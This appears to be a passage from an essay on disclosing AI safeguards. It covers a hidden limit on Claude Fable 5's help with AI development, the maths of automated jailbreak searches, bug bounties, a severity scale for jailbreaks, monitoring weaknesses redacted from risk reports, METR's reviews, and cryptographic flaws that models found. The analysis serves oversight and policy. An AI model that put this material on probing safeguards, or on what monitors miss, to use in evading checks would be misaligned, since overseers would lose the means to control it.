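On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), listed three areas in which classifiers would intervene: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Requests in these areas would go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

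The post left out a fourth area, the development of leading language models. Anthropic disclosed this one in the system card, a long document about the model's abilities and safety that it published at the same time. The disclosure was on page 13, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic rewrote the passage two days later, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original in full.

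The original passage covered requests for help with, for example, the systems that train a model across many computers, or the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness without telling the user. To do this, Anthropic could alter the prompt, add "steering vectors" (numbers that shift the model's internal activations towards or away from some behaviour), or apply a small set of fine-tuned weights. The passage gave these methods as examples, so it is unclear which of them the company used.

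| | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | AI development, at launch | AI development, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to a flagged request in Anthropic's apps | Opus 4.8 answered it | Fable 5 answered it with reduced effectiveness | Opus 4.8 answered it |
| Did the user see a notice? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where Anthropic first described this | Launch post and system card | System card only | Public statements, then the revised system card |

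Anthropic estimated that the hidden changes would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The first figure makes the effect look negligible, but the second suggests that it could be large for a few customers. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected requests and sent an average amount of traffic, the share of their requests affected would be

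$$\frac{0.03\%}{0.1\%}=30\%.$$

Companies that build AI models probably send far more than the average. If they sent a hundred times the average, the share would fall to 0.3%. Nobody outside Anthropic could check either estimate, because users couldn't see which requests the classifiers had flagged.

The passage also didn't say how much worse the answers would be. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) still confirms that the first version of the policy involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It adds that early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning, and that the version released to the public didn't increase the model's apparent distress. The finding about distress concerns a possible side effect on the model and is of little help in judging the quality of its answers. Critics called the policy "secret sabotage". The documents support the claim that Anthropic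 secretly weakened answers, but they don't show that it planted errors in anyone's work.

The policy became known because people read the system card. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI safety experts as well as Anthropic's usual critics began protesting within hours of the release. On 10 June the company said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible, and on 11 June it published a revised system card. Flagged requests in Anthropic's apps would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Programs that connect directly to the service would by default get a refusal with a stated reason.

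The new arrangement had only just started when Anthropic suspended access to the whole model on 12 June under a US government export-control directive.

### Why Anthropic hid the changes, and what critics objected to

Anthropic gave separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. It worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic pointed out that a technical restriction also works on those most willing to break them.

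Anthropic kept the safeguard secret partly to save time. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* opposes the policy but explains the security argument for it in more detail. Many automated attacks on safeguards try one wording after another and keep whatever gets closer to success. An attacker who is notified that the safeguard has fired knows at once that a wording failed, but one who gets only a somewhat worse answer has to measure its quality to find out.

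A standard formula for comparing two success rates gives an idea of the extra work. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, an attacker needs about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials of each kind. Suppose that the full model solves 80% of some set of tasks and the weakened one 70%. The formula then gives about 290 trials, where a visible notice would settle the matter in one. Testing a thousand wordings this way would take about 290,000 trials. A large drop in quality would be much easier to spot, so the argument works best for a safeguard that doesn't do very much.

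A commenter on the same post called the policy security by obscurity and predicted that a well-funded Chinese laboratory would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another replied that this would be hard for someone who had never seen the model's full performance on such work. Neither had evidence, and Anthropic withdrew the mechanism before anyone published a test. The calculation supports the second commenter's view in the case of an automated search, but a laboratory that only wanted to know whether its answers were weakened could easily run a few hundred trials.

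*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also asks why, if silence is safer, Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the stakes seem higher. The company's statement suggests that it had robust visible safeguards ready for those areas but not for AI development, in which case it was using secrecy to make up for an unfinished classifier.

The main practical objection was that users can't report a mistake they can't see. User reports had helped Anthropic improve earlier classifiers, and Fable 5's visible classifiers soon needed them too. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) describes a disease researcher whose session switched to Opus 4.8 after he typed only "hello!". The software recorded the switch, so he could identify the problem and file a bug report. If a hidden safeguard had made the same mistake,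 he would have had a slightly worse assistant with no sign of the cause. The safeguard's scope could also have grown without outsiders noticing.

The policy created doubt among people it wasn't aimed at. Safety researchers study how models learn and often train them, which is close to the work Anthropic wanted to restrict. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of its author's friends in the field could tell whether their research would be affected, and that they were very hesitant to use the model. This is an anecdote from the first 24 hours, but it resembles the reaction of the Tularosa testers who suspected decoys that weren't there.

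Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Making the safeguard visible did not address this objection, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that a company may legitimately stop rivals from using its model against it, but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake, which Anthropic corrected within 48 hours.

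Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false alarms from the visible safeguard while the company refined the classifiers. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had already been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader said Opus 4.8's work was good enough that they wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. The visible safeguard may have interfered with more harmless work than the hidden one, but those users could at least complain or try another model.

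### How quickly each condition could change

Anthropic changed the Fable 5 safeguard about two days after release. It could do so quickly because the safeguard ran on the company's servers and the other three areas already had a visible fallback. Anthropic replaced the safeguard's response but kept its condition, so requests about building leading models still triggered the classifiers. Knowing the condition didn't give rivals a password or any other input that restored the full model.

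The test string lasted much longer. It had been public for about half a year when it stopped the Wikipedia agent, and Anthropic patched it within about two months after that. The agent's operator took only about three days to make the string useless against that agent. A new string would have had the same problem as soon as Anthropic published it. One of Aphyr's commenters predicted a longer-lasting fix, in which the service would respond to the string in a developer's own request but not in material that Claude reads from elsewhere. Frichette doesn't explain how the actual patch worked.

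It isn't known whether Anthropic ever used the decoy tools or changed them after the leak, so we can't measure how long replacing them took. New decoys would probably have been quick to make, but Anthropic couldn't make the whole scheme secret from rivals again once 40,000 copies of the code were in circulation.

These speeds are poor evidence about trained triggers. The Fable 5 condition was a classifier's judgement about a topic, the decoys depended on settings in ordinary software, and the test string was public. None of the cases involved an attacker recovering a random phrase from a model's weights or a provider retraining a model to replace such a phrase. The cases also don't show whether the hidden measures worked, because nobody has published figures on how many rivals the decoys misled or how much the weakened answers slowed AI development.

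Three cases from one company can't show how common hidden conditions are. Any such list leaves out conditions that stayed secret or that other companies never described. The Fable 5 dispute arose partly because Anthropic had written the policy down where outsiders could find it. A company that weakened 0.03% of its answers and published nothing would probably have faced no protest.

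## Who should be told about a hidden safeguard

A developer that never mentions a hidden safeguard avoids complaints about it, but also loses the help of outsiders who might have found its faults. Long before anyone put triggers into language models, the legal scholar Peter Swire proposed a way to weigh such effects in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other: "there is no security through obscurity," from computer scientists, and "loose lips sink ships," from wartime posters. Swire thought each was right under different conditions, depending on how much publication would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

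| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Encryption algorithms usually belong in the open-source cell, because attackers can get them anyway and reviewers find mistakes in them. A convoy's route belongs in the military cell. The information-sharing cell covers facts that would help both attackers and defenders, such as what the FBI and the CIA each know about a suspect. Whoever holds such a fact should tell trusted defenders and try to keep it from everyone else.

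Swire also asked when hiding a defence works at all, and named five variables:

- how well the hidden feature works against a first attack
- how many attacks there are
- how much an attacker learns from each one
- how far attackers tell each other what they have learned
- how easily the defender can change the feature before the next attack

A covered pit catches the first soldier who crosses a field. Later soldiers can cross safely if they saw him fall or heard about it, unless someone has dug a new pit. Swire expected secrecy to work poorly for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms, which attackers can probe repeatedly with little effort.

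A simple calculation shows how much the later variables matter. If each attempt has a probability $\ell$ of revealing the hidden feature, the feature survives $N$ attempts with probability

$$(1-\ell)^N .$$

If $\ell$ is 1%, a customer who makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of learning nothing. If a thousand such customers pool their results, the chance that none of them finds the secret is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, which is almost zero. If the provider gives each customer a different secret, one customer's results don't reveal another's secret, so each customer again has a 90% chance of learning nothing.

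The numbers in this example are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. When Shostack (2004) raised this problem on a security blog, Swire agreed that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn. He also conceded that if attackers need only good-enough information rather than the best, there is less reason to withhold it.

### The secret prompt and the released lock

A secret prompt on a provider's server does fairly well on Swire's variables because it worked in tests and the provider can limit attempts and keep replacing the string. Its weak point is that customers can tell each other how to make the model reveal its system prompt, then use the same request on each new string.

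The provider has good reason to publish the method and keep only the string secret. Li and Kim discovered the rival-string attack by working from the method's public code. A provider that had kept the method secret would have had to discover the problem itself or learn of it from an attack.

In a mailing-list exchange with Swire, the security researcher Aitel (2004) objected that an attacker can run any program as often as needed. Swire answered that this isn't so when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access. Language models available only through a company's service fit that description, although a customer can usually send a great many requests before anybody objects.

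Released weights meet almost none of the conditions under which secrecy helps, because attackers can make unlimited attempts and share an unlocked copy, and the developer can't change the lock. The developer should still keep the password secret, since Swire makes an exception for passwords and private keys. But hiding how the lock works would delay attackers only briefly and could mislead customers about what the lock can withstand.

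Another reason for openness about a released model comes from Swire, who found that publication helps defenders most when there are many of them, there is no private channel to the friendly ones, and no authority can make them all install a defence. The companies that download and host an open-weight model are in this position. If the model's refusals depend on a protective string in the system prompt, every host has to know the string, and it is no longer secret once thousands of companies know it. If the developer tells none of them, the model runs without the protection.

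### From private reports to deadlines

Security researchers have argued for decades about the closely related question of whom to tell about a flaw in somebody else's product. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a student, disabled a large part of the early internet. Carnegie Mellon University then set up the CERT Coordination Center, which took private reports of flaws, passed them to the software's maker and published an advisory when a fix was ready. In those years it set no deadline for fixes, so a maker could ignore a flaw for as long as nobody else talked about it.

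Researchers who lost patience began practicing full disclosure, publishing everything they knew about a flaw at once, often with working attack code. Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list for this purpose in 1993. Publication embarrassed software makers into acting and let administrators protect themselves, but criminals also read the list. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy" and argued that it had given the writers of worms such as Code Red a blueprint.

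CERT had by then chosen a compromise. From October 2000 it normally published a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had fixed it. Researchers now call this approach coordinated disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, allows 90 days. If the maker meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, to give users time to install the fix. In 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, without giving details of the flaw.

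The Radboud team followed a similar practice with the Mifare card. It told NXP and the Dutch government about the flaw in March 2008 and planned to publish in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication, and on 18 July the court refused. The judge held that freedom of expression protects the publication of scientific results, and that NXP had not shown a strong enough reason to restrict it. The judge thought any damage would result from NXP's decision to make and sell a flawed chip, not from the article about it.

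Other courts have been less willing to allow publication. In August 2008 a US judge temporarily barred three MIT students from presenting flaws in Boston's transit tickets. The order lapsed after ten days. It achieved very little because the conference had already handed out the slides and the transit agency had put the students' confidential report in a public court file. In 2013 the High Court in London stopped Flavio Garcia, one of the Mifare researchers, and two colleagues from publishing the cipher in a common car immobiliser. They had warned the chip's maker roughly nine months earlier. The judge was concerned about the number of cars at risk and the doubtful origin of the software they had used to work out the cipher. The researchers published in 2015 with one sentence removed.

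### What happens after disclosure

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, measured whether public disclosure of a flaw makes vendors patch it sooner. Using records from CERT and SecurityFocus, which hosted Bugtraq, they estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch for an unpatched flaw at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any day without disclosure, half of all patches would take more than about 69 days. With disclosure, the chance would rise to about 2.5% a day, and half would take more than about 27 days.

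Attackers also respond to disclosure. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that had been attacked before anyone disclosed them. Attackers had used the flaws for between 19 days and 30 months, with a median of about eight months. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

Both sides can cite these figures. Attacks on some flaws rose enormously after disclosure, which supports Culp's point. But secrecy had not protected the victims of the earlier attacks, who couldn't defend themselves against flaws they had never heard of. The study could count only flaws that attackers had found, so it doesn't show how many others stayed harmless because nobody published them. More attacks also don't necessarily mean more damage, because many of the later targets may already have been patched.

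In 2017 the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that included EternalBlue, the Windows attack that the Tularosa testers later tried. ISACA's *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity* reports that WannaCry, malicious software that used two of the leaked tools, compromised 240,000 machines on its first day. Keeping EternalBlue secret had not prevented its use in the end, and the owners of those machines had not acted on the warning they got when Microsoft released a patch about two months earlier.

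Disclosure deadlines make less sense when nobody can supply a quick fix. Spectre, a family of flaws in processor design, became public in 2018. According to a post on Computer Architecture Today, the publicity may have done little good, because the attacks were so complicated that criminals had hardly used them. The post adds that engineers might not have developed countermeasures without the publicity, but that the countermeasures might have come too late anyway. A flawed safeguard in released model weights is similarly hard to fix. A ninety-day deadline would give hosting companies time to add filters around the model, but the developer could not repair the released copies however long the deadline was.

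### Four things to disclose

A developer of an AI safeguard has more choices than to publish or to stay silent, because different people need different facts about it.

| Fact | Who has most use for it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That the safeguard exists | Anyone whose requests it may affect | A reason to look for it |
| What it blocks | Users, customers and researchers | An idea of which requests to disguise |
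| How it works | Reviewers and auditors | A start on an attack designed for it |
| The exact trigger | Staff who run and replace it | The locked ability, or a string to train against |

Anthropic published the first two facts about Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in detail and the third in outline. It explained that classifiers sort requests into four groups. They are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk" work, such as penetration testing, which professionals do legitimately but which the classifiers can't distinguish from a real attack. They are meant to allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems, tends to be defensive, but Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of it as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous requests get through.

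An attacker learns little from this list of blocked topics, because anyone who wants to write ransomware already expects a refusal and could confirm it with one attempt. A penetration tester learns much more from seeing that a refusal is deliberate and that rewording the request isn't the solution. The argument for Anthropic's concealed limits on AI development is that visible refusals help attackers refine their wording. That argument doesn't apply here, since the list gives no feedback on any particular wording.

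Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts and doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing them. A company with this policy couldn't put a secret protective string in its system prompt without making an exception. It would have to remove the string from the published version and tell readers that something was missing. This seems a reasonable compromise, because knowing that a string exists would help an attacker far less than knowing the string.

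### Paying people to find the faults

Outsiders can test a safeguard without a full description of it. Anthropic invites researchers to report ways round Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for software makers. Many companies pay for such reports, which gives people who find a flaw some reason to report it to the developer instead of selling it to criminals.

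An earlier Anthropic test shows why it helps to invite many people. The company had published the method behind its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Invited testers attacked a prototype for two months, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets answers to all the forbidden test questions. In February 2025 Anthropic put a newer version online for about a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The comparison isn't exact because the versions differed, but a developer that had stopped after the private test would have overestimated its filter.

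Anthropic has also drafted a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, so that developers and governments can discuss them in the same terms. The need for this was clear in June 2026, when the US government forced the company to withdraw Fable 5. According to Anthropic's statement, reproduced by Willison, the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, and officials described the suspected jailbreak only verbally. A developer may be unable to fix a problem if the regulator that found it keeps the details secret.

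The draft scale adds up four scores. Two measure what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, and a third measures how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. The fourth, "discoverability", measures how easily an attacker could obtain the method. This score is at its maximum for a public jailbreak and zero for one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

It is sensible to treat a published jailbreak as more urgent, but this means a developer could lower a jailbreak's initial rating by persuading the finder to keep quiet, without changing anything in the model. The finder's silence doesn't prevent someone else from making the same discovery, and the attackers in Bilge and Dumitraş's data had typically been using undisclosed flaws for months. Anthropic can raise the final level above the calculated one, for example when it has no prospect of a fix, but can never lower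 it. It would be safer still to score discoverability by how hard the method was to find, and to record separately whether anyone has published it.

### What auditors see and readers don't

Some facts are too useful to attackers to publish but too important to leave to the developer's judgement alone. These belong in Swire's information-sharing cell, and in AI they usually go to an outside evaluator. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own systems.

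In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

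So people who had only the public version had reason to trust the monitoring more than they should have. The redaction removed evidence that pointed towards a worse conclusion, whereas redactions often remove details such as a name or a server address and leave a document's argument intact. Outsiders know about the missing evidence only because an independent reader saw both versions and was free to say so.

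Jurkovic and colleagues based METR's review entirely on the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But the public may never learn about a review that a developer vetoes, so a record of favourable reviews is hard to interpret unless the evaluator can at least announce a veto.

METR secured part of this for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on redacted material. The findings did depend on such material. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR published a table describing what it could and couldn't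 discuss. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) points out that readers still can't check the central conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions, which gives an evaluator a reason to soften its criticism.

Anthropic's stated reason for those redactions was that the information could help other developers advance faster. That is a competitive reason, which differs from the security reason of keeping a safeguard's weak points from attackers. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the two kinds of reason as largely independent, so a company can have a strong commercial motive to hide something whose publication would improve security. If a developer describes both kinds of information only as "sensitive", nobody can judge either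 reason. The developer could label each redaction with its reason and let the evaluator confirm the label.

A public conclusion can also be worded differently from the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version described the research speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording would not have revealed anything that needed to stay secret.

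### The developer's reasons for withholding

Anthropic has a good argument for withholding some details. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, explains that the company described specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The attacker here might be a model. A future Claude trained on the public report could learn what its monitors miss, and no developer can currently be certain that a model would never use such knowledge. In Swire's terms, training data lets one generation of attackers inform the next. The blogger thought the decision was reasonable but still a loss of transparency.

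The same report lists ten measures that protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of them and didn't say which six. Knowing which measures have gaps would help a thief. But a customer or regulator can't tell whether the redacted caveats are trivial, and has to rely on whoever has read the full text.

Once a developer has repaired a fault, it has much less reason to keep the fault secret. Anthropic disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for its data-labelling contractors. About 133 million exchanges went through without them, and the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. A later review of the stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the fault. According to TNW's *Anthropic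 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published such failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps, but no rival had published anything comparable.

TNW also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can now demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so. The company had asked Claude to review the report, and one incident remained redacted even though Claude judged it important and publishable in some form. An auditor who could overrule the company on what to redact would be more useful than one who can only read what the company provides.

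### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

The largest test of these ideas so far concerns encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They published the remedy, which is to move to newer "post-quantum" encryption standards based on different mathematics, but restricted access to the findings and did not disclose which algorithms are affected, the researchers' methods or the exact dates of discovery.

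Before this, people outside the companies and the government had very little evidence. On 28 November, Cook (2026), a mathematical consultant, discussed speculation that AI companies were withholding dangerous cryptographic results and gave a reason to suspect they weren't, in the blog post *Cryptography in the Age of AI*. US agencies issued their warning four days later. Cook, an expert relying on public evidence, guessed wrong because companies that were withholding results looked the same from outside as companies that had none to withhold.

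The partial announcement could easily confuse people. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two official notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while in the other, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be correct if the danger is serious but some way off. People who have to decide how much to spend on replacement, and by when, can't tell from this how far off it is. Bitcoin owners also can't learn from the companies whether the flaws affect elliptic curves, the type of mathematics bitcoin depends on.

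Withholding the algorithm's name may also hide less than it seems to. The post-quantum standards replace a few well-known public-key systems, so a specialist who reads the advice to adopt them already has a clue where to look. The methods are probably the more valuable secret. Publishing them would help attackers at once, while defenders need months or years to replace their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, even though they have known about the problem longer than almost anyone. Replacement comes too late for messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, and only delaying publication of the attack can still protect those.

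Shafi Goldwasser, who worked on the undetectable backdoors and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, accepts this reason for caution in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers while they assess a discovery and prepare defences, but she distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

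Anthropic's behaviour a few days earlier fits that distinction. On 30 November it published in full a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, which underlie some of the post-quantum standards. Goldwasser estimates that attacking today's systems this way would take astronomical resources. Publication therefore gave attackers almost nothing, while cryptographers could check the result and choose safer settings. The balance between helping attackers and helping cryptographers is different for the unpublished weaknesses, because they affect encryption already in use.

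Her doubt about containment also limits how long the secrecy can be justified. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others with similar models could do the same. With each month, an adversary is more likely to have the methods, so withholding them is less likely to protect anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publication, whereas Project Zero sets one with its first report. They could tie a date to the migration, for example by publishing once the most critical systems have moved. In the meantime, they could let independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence and state publicly how urgent they are.
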